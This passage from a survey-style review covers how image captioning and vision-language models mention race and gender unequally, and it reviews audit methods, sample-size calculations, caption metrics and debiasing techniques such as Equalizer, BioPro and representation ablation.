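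Gender labels can also come from the captions themselves. *Men Also Like Shopping* marked an image as male or female if any caption contained "man" or "woman", and dropped images whose captions mentioned both. Zhao and colleagues compared labels made this way with their workers' judgements. Of the 5,413 images with a caption label, the workers' labels agreed for 66.3% and disagreed for only 1.4%. The other 32.3% had no reliable single gender.

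An auditor relying on captions would also lose most of the usable images. Workers assigned a gender to 10,780 images, but the captions gave the same label for only a third of them (3,591). Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the rule by leaving out images where everyone appeared small, adding words such as "boy" and "lady", and requiring more captions to mention a gender. These changes helped, but every version still mislabelled images or left many unlabelled.

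The main problem for an audit is that the rule discards every image whose captions don't mention gender, which a longer word list cannot fix. Suppose there are 100 images of women and 100 of men. Every caption names gender for 90 of the images of women and 60 of the images of men, while the captions for the rest use only words like "surfer". The true mention rates are 90% and 60%. Labels taken from the captions would cover only those 90 women and 60 men, so both measured rates would be 100%.

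For race, hardly any images would remain, because COCO's workers mentioned it so rarely.

### Detecting a mention

A search for race words returns false matches, such as the "white baby stroller" in Flickr30K, and even a few can outnumber the true matches when those are rare. In the Flickr30K baby captions, workers named race in 0.2% of captions for white babies and 4.4% for Black babies, a ratio of 22. If a careless search also wrongly flagged 1% of the captions in each group, the rates would become 1.2% and 5.4%, and the ratio would fall to 4.5.

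Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they searched for demeaning words, and reported three counts. The lower bound includes a word only if all its dictionary meanings are demeaning, the upper bound includes it if any meaning is, and the main estimate uses the word's most common meaning. For VinVL's captions of 14,560 images from the web, the main estimate was 28 captions, with bounds of seven and 613.

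The bounds would be even less informative for race words, because "black" and "white" are also colours. The lower bound would exclude nearly every mention that uses them, and the upper bound would include every phrase like "white shirt". Someone has to read the captions, as Zhao and colleagues did for ambiguous words in COCO.

An auditor who reads only the flagged captions will catch false matches but not missed mentions. Suppose a search flags 100 of 10,000 captions. If the auditor reads 300 of the others at random and finds no race words, the search could still have missed mentions in up to about 1% of the unflagged captions, roughly as many as it flagged. To rule out a serious shortfall, the auditor would need to read several thousand unflagged captions, or widen the search until it misses very little and discard the false matches by hand.

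A second model can do much of this reading if people check its work. Howard and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out stereotypes from lists of words that other models had used unusually often for some groups. In a manual check, its precision was 0.82, which means that 82% of the words it picked were stereotypical. Precision doesn't measure how many stereotypes it missed. Deciding whether "black" refers to a person or a coat is also a different task, so an audit of mention would need its own check. Preferably, this would test each group separately, because a model that recognises "Black woman" more reliably than "white woman" would introduce a difference in the measured rates of mention that isn't in the captions.

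Before counting, an auditor has to decide whether indirect markers of race count as mentions. In Fraser and Kiritchenko's study of model-generated text, "afro" and "dreadlock" appeared disproportionately for Black people and "blonde" for white people. "Urban", "diverse" and "ethnic" also appeared disproportionately for Black people, and the researchers class these words as possible euphemisms, but "urban" may just describe a street. An auditor can report one rate for explicit race words and another that adds hair, skin and similar markers, so readers can see how much of the gap depends on the definition.

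Finding mentions of gender requires a list of nouns, pronouns and adjectives that indicate it, and standard resources have gaps. Wang and colleagues point out that WordNet, a widely used database of English word meanings, lacks "non-binary" and "genderqueer". A search based on WordNet would miss the mention of gender in "a non-binary person".

### How many images an audit needs

COCO has few images of some groups. Only 226 of the 15,762 labelled images (1.4%) are of darker-skinned women. At the workers' mention rate for Black people, 0.54%, captioning each of these images once would produce about one mention on average (226 × 0.0054 = 1.2), with a 29% chance of none.

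If exactly one caption named race, the measured rate would be 0.4%. A 95% interval calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small counts, runs from about 0.1% to 2.5%, so the true rate could be several times lower or higher. Even if no captions named race, the true rate could still be about 1.3%.

The number of images needed depends on the two rates. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual approximation for the size of each group is:

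n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true mention rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 430 images per group, while distinguishing 10% from 40% takes only about 30. For COCO's rates of 0.03% and 0.54%, the formula gives about 1,700 per group, although it is rough when mentions are this rare. COCO has only 1,096 labelled images of darker-skinned people, counting both women and men.

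Generating more descriptions of the same images adds less information than their number suggests, because a model that names someone's race once will probably do so again. To estimate the equivalent number of independent descriptions, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of descriptions per image and r is the correlation between descriptions of the same image. Huang and colleagues collected 16 descriptions of each of 140 pictures per racial group, or 2,240 per group. If r were 0.8, these would be equivalent to about 170 independent descriptions. An auditor can avoid overconfidence by calculating one rate per image, or by resampling whole images when estimating the confidence interval.

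Repeated descriptions of the same image are still useful because they show whether a model names race for half the people every time or for everyone half the time. A single description per image cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Matched photographs and generated images

A gap between groups may come from differences in the pictures, such as traditional dress, rather than from the describer. Auditors can control for this by pairing similar photographs or by generating images that differ only in the person shown.

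Zhao and colleagues' matched photographs are an example of pairing. They show real people, but the scenes are only similar, and matching reduces the number of images, leaving only 438 photographs of darker-skinned people. That is about enough to tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%, but only about 90 of them would show women if matching didn't change the share of women.

Fraser and Kiritchenko took the other approach with PAIRS, a set of 200 counterfactual images made with the image generator Midjourney. Each of its 50 scenes, such as someone cooking or waiting for a train, appears in four versions, with a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. The researchers generated one version, asked Midjourney for variations with a different person, and checked by eye that nothing else important had changed, though small differences in the background remained.

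Their main tests measured assumptions about people rather than mention. They asked four VLMs two-choice questions, such as whether someone in hospital scrubs was a doctor or a nurse. All four models chose the mostly male job more often for men than for women. On questions about social status, three of the four tended to rate white people higher, and the difference was statistically significant for two. The models showed no significant racial difference when choosing between innocent and criminal explanations of a scene.

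Fraser and Kiritchenko came closer to mention when they compared the words in longer replies to their six prompts. They report that "African-American" and "Black" appeared often for Black people, while the models did not use "Caucasian" or "white" for white people. This is the expected pattern, but their method cannot measure its size. It gives each word a score:

s(w) = log₂(share of the words in one group's text that are w / share in the other group's text)

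Fraser and Kiritchenko listed words that scored above 0.6, meaning they were more than about 1.5 times as frequent in one group's text. A word could reach that score by appearing ten times in one long story. The method can also overlook "white". Descriptions of both groups mention white shirts and walls, which pulls the word's score towards zero even if the models sometimes call people white.

The prompt about how Americans perceive groups may have affected the word lists too. One model, InstructBLIP, used "Caucasian", "Hispanic" and "Asian American" more for Black people, which suggests that it was naming several groups for comparison. These words would not count as mentions of the pictured person's race.

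An auditor could use PAIRS to measure unequal mention by asking a model for one plain description of each image. The set contains 100 pairs that match a Black person with a white person of the same gender in the same scene. Pairs where the model mentions both people's race, or neither's, don't affect the gap. If the model mentioned only the Black person's race in 12 pairs and only the white person's in two, the gap would be 10 percentage points. A split this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time if race made no difference. Without pairing, detecting a gap of this size would take several hundred unrelated photographs.

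Howard and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 171,000 generated images of people in various occupations. The images cover six racial groups, and some sets also vary age, body type or tattoos. Five open VLMs and GPT-4o produced over 57 million responses. The researchers measured toxic language, stereotypes, words linked to competence, and how the models rated people as employees. They did not calculate how often the models mentioned race.

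One study measured differences in toxicity by subtracting the lowest score from the highest within each set of matching images. These differences were usually small. In the 10% of sets varying race and gender that had the largest differences, images of Black women and Black men accounted for 40–50% of the highest scores, although these were only two of the 12 groups.

Unequal mention could have contributed to that result. Howard and colleagues used Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, and acknowledge that it may score text about different social groups differently. If Perspective rates a sentence as more toxic merely because the sentence contains "Black", a model that names race mainly for Black people will seem more toxic towards them. Perspective's scores agreed substantially with human ratings, but recording race words too would show how much of the difference those words explain.

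The stereotype lists contain race words for some groups, such as "African-American" for Black women and men, but like the PAIRS lists, they don't include mention rates.

Unlike a photograph, a picture generated from the words "a Black woman" shows what the generator has learned to associate with those words, and its subject may look more stereotypical than most real people do. Howard and colleagues also discuss the philosophical objection that changing someone's race while keeping everything else the same makes no sense, because race shapes a person's whole life. They reply that they are altering an image, not a person. This answers the objection for a test of how a model reacts to appearance, but it also limits the test to appearance.

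Generated images are poor material for checking correctness. The person in a PAIRS image has no nationality or identity, so the label "African-American" cannot be correct. Real photographs of people who have described themselves are better for that part of an audit, and can also show whether a pattern in generated images carries over to real ones. Howard and colleagues checked this for toxicity on 4,934 real images and again found the highest scores for Black people, though the scenes were not matched.

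### Scores that react to race words

Developers often rate captions with an automatic score instead of counting mentions. CLIPScore, for instance, measures how closely CLIP's embeddings of a caption and an image align, and needs no human caption for comparison. It is not a reliable check on whether a race word is correct, because the presence of the word itself can also affect the score.

In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding adjectives to simple captions while keeping the image the same. Compared with a neutral word such as "typical", "African" lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while "American" and "European" raised it by about 1%. When they edited captions written by people, those containing "African" scored about 5% lower than matched versions. The adjectives ranked in the same order on three other scores based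 on trained models, including one with GPT-5 as the judge, but the differences were smaller.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the score does not simply penalise claims that an image cannot support. A photograph of an ordinary bed supports "American bed" no more than it supports "African bed", yet only "African bed" loses points. The argument is reasonable, but the two phrases may not be equally likely to be true. Most of COCO's photographs come from Europe and the United States, so a bed in one of them is probably American or European. CLIP may be responding to signs of where a picture was taken.

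They also suggest that CLIP associates some adjectives with negative words such as "ugly", and report a correlation of about 0.7 between this association and the change in score. The correlation is weak evidence for this explanation because it comes from only seven cultural adjectives.

The 7% drop does not establish that CLIPScore penalises a caption for calling a Black person Black, because many of the test captions describe objects. CLIP generally matched Black faces better to phrases that named their race, so the effect on descriptions of people may be smaller or reversed. An auditor would have to test this with correct race words for every group.

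Even a small effect on CLIPScore matters when developers use it to choose between systems. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if two systems' average scores differ by 0.7%, changing the cultural adjectives would reverse which one scores higher in about 16% of comparisons. They propose correcting the score by subtracting each caption's measured sensitivity to such changes, which reduced the typical shift caused by cultural adjectives from 3.4% to 2.2%.

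A different weakness of scores that compare a caption with human reference captions, such as CIDEr, is that they can penalize correct mentions of race. COCO's workers nearly always left race out, so when a system correctly writes "a Black man," usually none of the five references will contain the word "Black."

### What a metric rewards

Wang and colleagues deliberately build a similar preference into one of their measures. They look for words that a caption should not have included, because such errors may come from stereotypes. One kind of error is a word for something that an image cannot show. They include ethnicity in this category, along with attractiveness, mood, occupation and other attributes. Any mention of ethnicity therefore counts against a system, even if the person pictured would agree with it.

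By this measure, 65% of VinVL's captions for 17,360 COCO images contained at least one unsupported word, a figure Wang and colleagues call an upper bound. Most of the cases involved things that seemed to be missing from the image, and 23% involved things an image cannot show. Ethnicity probably contributed little, since VinVL builds on Oscar, which had produced no race words in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

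They chose this rule because an observer needs outside information to infer someone's ethnicity from their appearance, and that information may be a stereotype. They also consider only harm to the people in the images, not to the people who hear the captions. A measure designed for blind listeners might count a missing race word as the error.

The difference matters when comparing systems. The table shows two measures for three systems that describe the hypothetical photographs of 80 white people and 20 Black people.

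| System | White people named | Black people named | Mention gap | Race words counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never names race | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 |
| Names race unevenly | 5% | 60% | 55 points | 16 |
| Names race evenly | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 60 |

The even system ranks last of the three if every race word counts as an error. The uneven system ranks last on the mention gap, and the other two tie. The even and uneven systems tie, at 12 out of 20, on the number of Black people whose race a listener learns. If an audit publishes both groups' mention rates and the accuracy of the words, readers can apply whichever standard they think is right.

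Wang and colleagues recognise that avoiding one harm can cause another. The list of harms they work from includes imposing an identity on people without their consent and erasing people by failing to recognise attributes associated with their group. Mentioning race in a caption can cause the first harm, while omitting it can cause the second. They present their measurement techniques as examples and recommend using several for each harm.

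Fraser and Kiritchenko have the same difficulty defining an unbiased answer. For a question such as "doctor or nurse?", they expect a model to decline or give the same answer for all four versions of a scene. They find it harder to set a standard for descriptions and stories, and question whether readers should be unable to tell which of the four images a text describes. They note that ignoring race can mean ignoring discrimination, but that a model that invents hardships for a Black character may spread stereotypes.

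A test that requires identical text for all four images would penalise a model for writing "a Black man cooking" and "a white man cooking", but an audit of mention rates would count those captions as equal treatment.

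## Ways to correct unequal mention

Before correcting unequal mention, a developer has to decide what equal mention would look like. A system could mention race for everyone, for no one, only where it is relevant, or only when the listener asks. Researchers who have changed models directly have mostly tried to make descriptions include less of this information, and they have worked more on gender than on race.

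### Four rules for one photograph

A photograph might show two women repairing a bicycle, with a Black woman holding the wheel and a white woman turning a spanner. An uneven description could read "A Black woman holds the wheel while another woman turns a spanner". The table shows what each rule would produce instead.

| Rule | Description | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name race for nobody | "Two women repair a bicycle. One holds the wheel while the other turns a spanner." | The listener learns neither woman's race |
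| Name race for everybody | "A Black woman holds the wheel of a bicycle while a white woman turns a spanner." | Either label could be wrong, and race comes before the activity |
| Name race where relevant | Either of the above, depending on where the photograph appears | Someone has to judge what is relevant |
| Name race on request | The first description, then each woman's race if the listener asks | The listener has to think of asking |

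If captions never mention race, the mention gap disappears, but a blind listener who pictures two white women when only one is white will hear nothing to correct the mistake. Mentioning everyone's race corrects it if the labels are right. If a model judges each person's race correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will label both women correctly in 81% of such photographs.

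Under the relevance rule, a caption would omit race in a repair manual and mention it in an article about a cycling club for Black women. But descriptions will be uneven if the writer considers the relevance of race only for the Black woman. Requiring writers to name the race of both women or neither would fix this photograph. Many annotators already do something similar, since they mainly write "white" when someone of another race is in the picture. This requirement would not help if each woman appeared alone in a separate photograph, so writers also have to be consistent across photographs.

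Under the request rule, listeners decide whether race is mentioned without knowing the race of the people pictured. They may ask more often about a protest than about a bicycle repair, but they can't ask more often because someone is Black unless another part of the description suggests it. The system must still answer equally well for everyone. Alt text can't answer questions, so for most images on the web someone has to choose one of the other rules in advance.

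Leaving out everyone's gender would mean writing "Two people repair a bicycle", which departs further from ordinary English than leaving out an adjective for race does.

### Instructions to annotators

Dataset builders can include a rule in the annotators' instructions before any captions are written. The Japanese project on COCO images banned the words "foreign" and "overseas" after its pilot. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe the ban but give no counts from before and after it, so it is weak evidence that such instructions work. Annotators could also still write "Western" or "European" instead.

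Zhao and colleagues suggest a broader instruction that tells annotators not to label gender or use racial descriptors. They offer it as an example of more explicit guidance and did not test it. It would change mentions of race very little, because COCO's annotators, and the models trained on their captions, rarely mentioned it.

The same instruction would greatly change how captions describe gender. COCO's training captions contain over 200,000 words for people, and more than half are gendered, according to Burns and colleagues. Removing all the gendered words would prevent annotators from guessing the gender of a distant snowboarder, but it would also remove "woman" from captions of people whom every annotator recognised as women.

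Annotators could write captions without race words and record each person's perceived race separately, with "unsure" as an option. Developers could then choose a rule for when captions mention race, and change it later without paying for new captions. Zhao and colleagues have already done part of this for COCO by collecting skin-tone and gender labels separately from the captions.

### Separating what is visible from what to say

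A captioning model trained on human captions normally learns what an image shows together with which parts of it people mention. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, built an image classifier that learns the two separately. In their example, people call a yellow scooter yellow but rarely say so of bananas, so a classifier trained on captions in the usual way may label bananas as not yellow.

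For each word, their model estimates the probability that the thing is visible and the probability that a person would mention it. It combines them as follows, with every probability depending on the image:

P(said) = P(said | visible) × P(visible) + P(said | not visible) × P(not visible)

The second half of the sum covers words that people use for things the image doesn't show. For a photograph of bananas, the model can give "yellow" a high probability of being visible and a low probability of being mentioned. It can then predict the caption correctly while still recognising that the bananas are yellow.

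Misra and colleagues trained the model on about 80,000 COCO images and 1,000 common words, without labels for what was visible. For the first two of four passes through the data, they trained it as if people mention whatever they see. It then learned when people don't. They tested it on the 73 types of object for which COCO has separate labels, using mean average precision, which is 100 when a model ranks every image containing an object above every image without it. The score rose from 63.7 for a standard model to 66.8, compared with 76.3 for a model trained on the full labels. The method therefore recovered about a quarter of the points lost by training on captions instead of full labels.

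For race, a developer could keep the model's estimate of what is visible but replace its learned rates of mention with an explicit rule. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability that one person looks white and a 95% probability that another looks Black. It has also learned that people mention race 1% of the time for someone who looks white and 30% of the time for someone who looks Black. Ignoring wrong guesses, it would mention race about 1% of the time for the white person and 29% for the Black person. If the developer replaced both learned rates with 100% when the listener asks about race and zero otherwise, the gap would disappear.

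Misra and colleagues did not try this. They wanted captions closer to human ones, so they gave the captioning system their model's predictions of what people would say. The system's score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, rose from 89.7 to 92.8. It thus got better at imitating human habits, including any unevenness in them.

Their training method would also have difficulty with race. The object that COCO's workers left out most often still appeared in captions about half as often as in images, but the workers mentioned race for fewer than 1% of people. If captions call only one person in 3,000 white, a model can't easily tell whether white people are rare or rarely described as white. It would need labels for perceived race that don't come from captions. A simple classifier trained on labelled faces, using CLIP's image features, recognised white and other faces about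 equally well, so a model can learn from such labels what captions leave out.

### Equalizer and uncertainty about gender

Equalizer, a 2018 method by Burns and colleagues, is the best-known early attempt to change how a captioning model names gender. It adds two terms to the usual training loss to make gendered words depend on the person in the image.

The first term uses copies of the training images in which a plain patch covers each person. Nothing in such a copy should reveal the person's gender, so "man" and "woman" should be equally probable. The loss is the difference between them:

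confusion = |P(woman | covered image) − P(man | covered image)|

The second term uses the original images and rewards a clear choice. When the human caption says "woman", the loss is approximately:

confidence loss = P(man | image) / P(woman | image)

If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, this loss is only 0.4. The model can therefore still give "person" a substantial probability, as long as it gives one gendered word a clearly higher probability than the other. Burns and colleagues gave the confusion term ten times the weight of the other two terms.

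The table compares Equalizer with the standard model and with a simpler method that penalized mistakes on gendered words ten times as heavily in training. The last two columns count every gendered word, right or wrong.

| Training | Wrong gender, women | Wrong gender, men | Gender named, women | Gender named, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.1% | 4.2% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| Costlier mistakes | 29.8% | 7.0% | 90.4% | 94.8% |
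| Equalizer | 13.0% | 4.6% | 70.4% | 63.6% |

Increasing the penalty for mistakes mainly led the model to use gendered words more often. Equalizer misidentified far fewer women as men, but it also widened the difference in how often the model named women's and men's gender, from about one percentage point to nearly seven. Burns and colleagues conclude that Equalizer treats women and men most alike, based on a measure that combines correct, wrong and neutral words. On that measure, the large fall in errors about women outweighs the wider gap in mentions.

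Equalizer also overused neutral words, sometimes writing "person" even when a person's gender seemed clear and the model was using the right part of the image. Its captions of men used the correct gender 59% of the time, down from 75%. This overuse may explain why its score on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human captions, fell from 25.2 to 24.3.

Burns and colleagues believe their approach could extend to race and ethnicity, but they did not test this. Just replacing the gendered words with race words would probably not close the mention gap. The added loss terms apply only where a human caption contains one of the chosen words, and COCO captions contain very few race words. The loss terms also compare "man" with "woman" and leave the model free to use neither, whereas unequal mention of race mainly concerns when a caption uses a race word at all.

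### BioPro and selective removal

Later methods can change a finished model without retraining it. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) presents one such method, SFID. It identifies the numbers in a model's internal representation that best predict gender, then replaces them with average values from images where gender was hard to predict. In one example, SFID changes the caption "A woman in a wetsuit surfing on a wave" to "A person on a surfboard in the water".

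Their main score combines the overall rate of wrong gender words with the difference between the rates for women and men. With equal numbers of women and men, a system that uses the wrong gender word for 3% of each group scores 3, while one that does so for 6% of women and no men scores 6.7, although both have the same overall error rate. Neutral words don't count as errors, so a system that called everyone "person" would score zero, the best possible result.

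Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BioPro*, developed a more selective method, meant to remove gendered words when a person's gender is unclear and keep them when it is clear. They began with 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that were similar except that one showed a man and the other a woman. Subtracting the model's representation of one image from that of the other leaves mainly the information about gender. They used these differences to calculate the main directions in which the representations vary with gender.

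BioPro then removes the part of a new image's representation that lies along those directions. For example, if the representation were just two numbers, (3, 4), and only the first encoded gender, the result would be (0, 4). The second number, which might encode the skateboard or the street, would stay the same.

To decide when to do this, BioPro measures how strongly the representation points along the main gender direction. This value tends to be larger for images in which gender is clear, so the method changes only images whose value is below a threshold. Lin and colleagues had 3,410 COCO images in which gender was unclear and 10,780 in which it was clear. They used half of the images to choose the threshold and the other half to test the method.

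They call their score the composite bias rate, or CBR:

CBR = √[U² + (C − C₀)²]

U is the percentage of captions with a gendered word when gender is unclear. C is the same percentage when gender is clear, and C₀ is C for the unchanged model. A lower score is better. A model that always wrote "person" would have a U of zero but would score badly because C would also be zero.

The table shows results for two versions of LLaVA, an open VLM. The two prompts instructed the model not to assign a gender when it was unclear from the image.

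| Method | LLaVA-1.5, unclear | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-1.5, CBR | LLaVA-NeXT, unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, CBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 36.2% | 80.3% | 36.2 | 15.9% | 72.6% | 15.9 |
| Prompt 1 | 21.8% | 61.8% | 28.6 | 8.3% | 48.9% | 25.1 |
| Prompt 2 | 16.3% | 54.9% | 30.2 | 7.1% | 38.7% | 34.6 |
| SFID | 35.5% | 79.7% | 35.5 | 16.3% | 73.4% | 16.4 |
| BioPro on every image | 20.3% | 61.9% | 27.4 | 11.3% | 55.5% | 20.5 |
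| BioPro, selective | 23.0% | 68.7% | 25.7 | 12.3% | 64.1% | 14.9 |

Selective BioPro has the best combined score on both models, and leaving clear images alone helps it keep more gendered words. On LLaVA-NeXT, though, the combined score improved by only about one point. LIBRA, another method in the comparison, edits finished captions to reduce gender bias, but it made both models guess people's gender more often. The share of unclear images with a gendered word rose from 36% to 64% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 16% to 69% on LLaVA-NeXT.

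BioPro is also less selective than its score suggests, because the data has about three times as many images where the person's gender is clear as images where it is unclear. On LLaVA-1.5, BioPro removed gendered words from the captions of 13% of the unclear images and nearly 12% of the clear ones. So for each caption in which it avoided an unsupported guess, it removed a gendered word from nearly three captions of people whose gender was clear. On LLaVA-NeXT, the number was more than seven. Some of the removed words may have been wrong, but the score doesn't measure that.

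Which method is best also depends on which mistakes matter more. Someone who mainly wants to avoid guesses about unclear figures might prefer the second prompt, despite its poor combined score. The score treats the unchanged model's rate for clear images as ideal. If that model named women's gender more often than men's, preserving its overall rate could preserve the gap. Lin and colleagues combine women and men in these results, so we can't tell whether it did.

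### Removing race words

In *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to make LLaVA-1.5 mention race less often. They recorded the model's internal activity on 1,000 examples that led it to mention a protected attribute, such as race, and on ordinary examples that excluded such mentions. The average difference between the two gave them a direction associated with mentioning the attribute. They removed the part of the model's activity along that direction as it wrote each word.

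The researchers calculated the direction from synthetic images and tested it on COCO photographs with Zhao and colleagues' labels. Race words fell by 65% in a count of word pairs that the researchers had partly checked by hand, and by 57% when GPT-4o identified the mentions. A third estimate, which used human labels to correct the automatic counts, gave a fall of 62% with a margin of 29 points either way, so the reduction is real but its size is uncertain.

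The descriptions seem to be about as accurate after the changes as before. GPT-4o judged that 64.5% of the original descriptions and 64.3% of the changed ones matched their photographs. The starting figure is low partly because GPT-4o tended to reject descriptions with any detail that wasn't in the image.

Ratzlaff and colleagues report total mentions instead of rates for each racial group, so these results don't show whether the mention gap closed. Across 300 responses about synthetic images, "Black" and "Asian" fell most in probability. "White" was not among the six words they list with the largest falls, perhaps because the model already seldom used it.

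Suppose a model describes 80 white and 20 Black people, and names race for 5% of the white people and 60% of the Black people. If the method cut mentions by 62% for both groups, those rates would fall to about 2% and 23%. Among people whose race the model leaves out, the share who are white would fall from 90.5% to about 84%, close to the 80% expected if the model named race equally often for both groups. Omissions would become less misleading mainly because the model would leave out race more often, including for about 15 of the 20 Black people, up from eight.

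Ratzlaff and colleagues consider this useful where commenting on someone's race would be offensive or irrelevant, but acknowledge that mentioning race isn't always undesirable. They point out that developers can strengthen such a direction as well as weaken it, so a product could in principle mention race more often on request. Strengthening it might increase mentions of "Black" much more than mentions of "white", which the researchers did not test.

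Ratzlaff and colleagues also used the method to reduce mentions of physical appearance, such as body type. Their follow-up, *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time via Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024), extends the approach to gender and age and adds Llama 3.2 Vision. It also introduces a version that needs no example data. This version slightly alters the model's representation of an image to make words for the chosen attribute more likely, then removes the direction in which the model's activity changed. The researchers report fewer mentions of all four attributes, but the goal is still to reduce mentions regardless of who is in the picture.

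### Prompts that reduce or increase mention

Users and app developers can change a prompt much more easily than a model's internal activity. The two prompts in the BioPro comparison reduced gender guesses more than selective BioPro did. They also removed many gendered words from captions of images where gender was clear, although the instruction was to avoid gender only when it was unclear. LLaVA evidently treated this conditional instruction partly as a general one.

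A vague request to avoid bias can increase it. In the follow-up study, Ratzlaff and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to rewrite its answers without bias. In another test, they asked it to explain any bias in its first answer before writing a new one. The table gives their counts of phrases that mention race or gender.

| Instruction | Race, synthetic images | Race, FACET photographs | Race, COCO photographs | Gender, COCO photographs |
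|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 | 635 | 374 | 617 |
| Rewrite without bias | 1,405 | 1,211 | 392 | 275 |

Mentions of race nearly doubled on two of the three sets of images and hardly changed on the third, where mentions of gender fell by more than half. When the model had to explain its bias first, its mentions of race on the synthetic images rose to 2,627. An instruction about bias may increase mentions of race because a model can't discuss racial bias without using racial terms. Ratzlaff and colleagues count phrases rather than descriptions, so a few answers that discuss race at length could account for much of the increase.

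A prompt that states the desired rule would avoid some of this ambiguity. For example, a developer could instruct the model to mention skin tone for every clearly visible person or for nobody, and to write "person" when someone's gender is unclear. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Ratzlaff and colleagues tested such a prompt. The developer would still have to check each group's mention rate, because LLaVA's results show that a model may not follow even a clear condition.

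### Writing guidelines and the listener's choice

Alt text guidelines usually favour mentioning traits when they are relevant. University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* tells writers to ask whether race, gender, disability or another trait is essential to understanding the image in context. For an image of activists in a course about disability and civil rights, it recommends saying that the group includes people of different races, genders, ages and disabilities. Without this information, a reader may miss why the image is there.

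The guidance also warns that leaving such details out can suggest that there is a "default" person. This warning conflicts with the advice to leave race out when it isn't essential to an image, as in the bicycle photograph. Writers can at least ask whether they would make the same choice if the two women swapped places.

The university quotes the accessibility specialist Léonie Watson, who suggests that readers probably imagine "a person" who looks like themselves. If so, a Black reader and a white reader would picture different people when a caption omits race. This does not fit well with reports from blind people of colour that other blind people regularly take them for white, unless most of those making the mistake are white themselves. The guidance offers no evidence on which account is right, or on whether following its advice changes what readers picture.

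When the writer knows the person, the university recommends using that person's own words. This avoids guesses but can make mention unequal again. If the Black woman with the bicycle has described herself as Black and the white woman has never mentioned her race, a writer who relies only on the women's own words will mention race only for the Black woman. The writer could ask the white woman about her race or describe her skin tone. The same problem could arise on a large scale if white people seldom volunteer their race.

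Listeners also differ in how often they want to hear about appearance, so no single rule suits everyone. An app could let each listener choose a lasting setting of "always", "never" or "only on request". A listener who chose "always" would hear the race or skin tone of both women and would have no reason to suspect that the first description had left something out. The listener chooses the setting before the system sees the photograph, so the setting can't depend on who is in it. The system could still use the women's own words to describe them.

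None of the interview studies or model tests measured whether such a setting makes descriptions more even. The setting also would not help if the underlying model described the Black woman but refused to describe the white woman, or the reverse.

### Physical details in place of labels

Most of the blind participants whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed preferred visible details to labels when a writer doesn't know how someone identifies. Describing someone as "a person with short hair and a defined jawline" avoids labeling them a man or a woman, but the listener may still imagine one or the other.

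Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, measured how closely people link physical descriptions to gender. Their dataset, GAPA, contains 316 descriptions, of which 170 came from AI models, 50 from study participants and 96 from novels. In 14,706 ratings, 304 people in the United States scored from 1 to 7 how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one gender, so nobody directly compared women and men on the same feature.

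For 53% of the descriptions, participants gave significantly higher ratings to one gender than to the others. That is about 167 descriptions, compared with the 16 or so expected by chance at the 5% significance level. Some of the remaining 47% may also be linked to a gender, because each description had only about 17 ratings per gender, too few to detect a weak link reliably.

The 53% also isn't an estimate for ordinary captions. The AI-written set includes phrases such as "an hourglass figure", which few people would consider neutral. The participants who wrote descriptions had just rated how strongly they associated the pictured people with a gender, which may have drawn their attention to gendered features. In their descriptions, high ratings for women tended to go with low ratings for men (a correlation of −0.61), while in descriptions from novels the two tended to rise together (0.27).

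Participants rated how likely people are to mention a feature for each gender, not which gender they would picture after hearing it. But if people are twice as likely to mention a feature for women as for men, hearing it should double the odds that the person is a woman. Three independent details of that strength would turn even odds into 8 to 1, or an 89% chance that the person is a woman. Real details overlap, since someone with long hair may also be more likely to wear earrings, so the effect would usually be smaller. Still, a full paragraph of physical details could indicate gender almost as clearly as the word "woman".

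This is a problem for a rule that aims to keep gender out of a description, but less so for listeners who want the same clues as sighted people and prefer to draw their own conclusions. Describing only physical details may serve non-binary people poorly. Few of the descriptions received their highest ratings for non-binary people, and participants agreed least about those ratings. A listener who hears only physical details will probably imagine a man or a woman. Someone who knows the person could prevent this mistake by using the word "non-binary".

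Wan and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the human ratings, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with ratings left out of its training. A developer could use the model to find descriptions that replace "woman" with strongly gendered details. It would work less well for listeners outside the United States if their associations differ, and it rates each feature without the rest of the description.

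GAPA doesn't measure race, but skin-tone words very likely carry racial information too, because people use skin colour to judge race. Suppose a writer uses "dark skin" to describe 18 of 20 Black people and four of 80 white people. A listener who hears the phrase should be about 82% sure the person is Black. In a more varied population, the phrase would be less specific, since it could also describe many South Asian or Indigenous people.

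Researchers could test how strongly listeners associate such words with race by repeating the GAPA ratings with racial groups in place of genders, and by asking blind participants whom they picture after hearing a whole description. The tests would need to cover hair as well as skin, because listeners may infer race more readily from "blonde" or "tightly curled" than from "medium skin tone."

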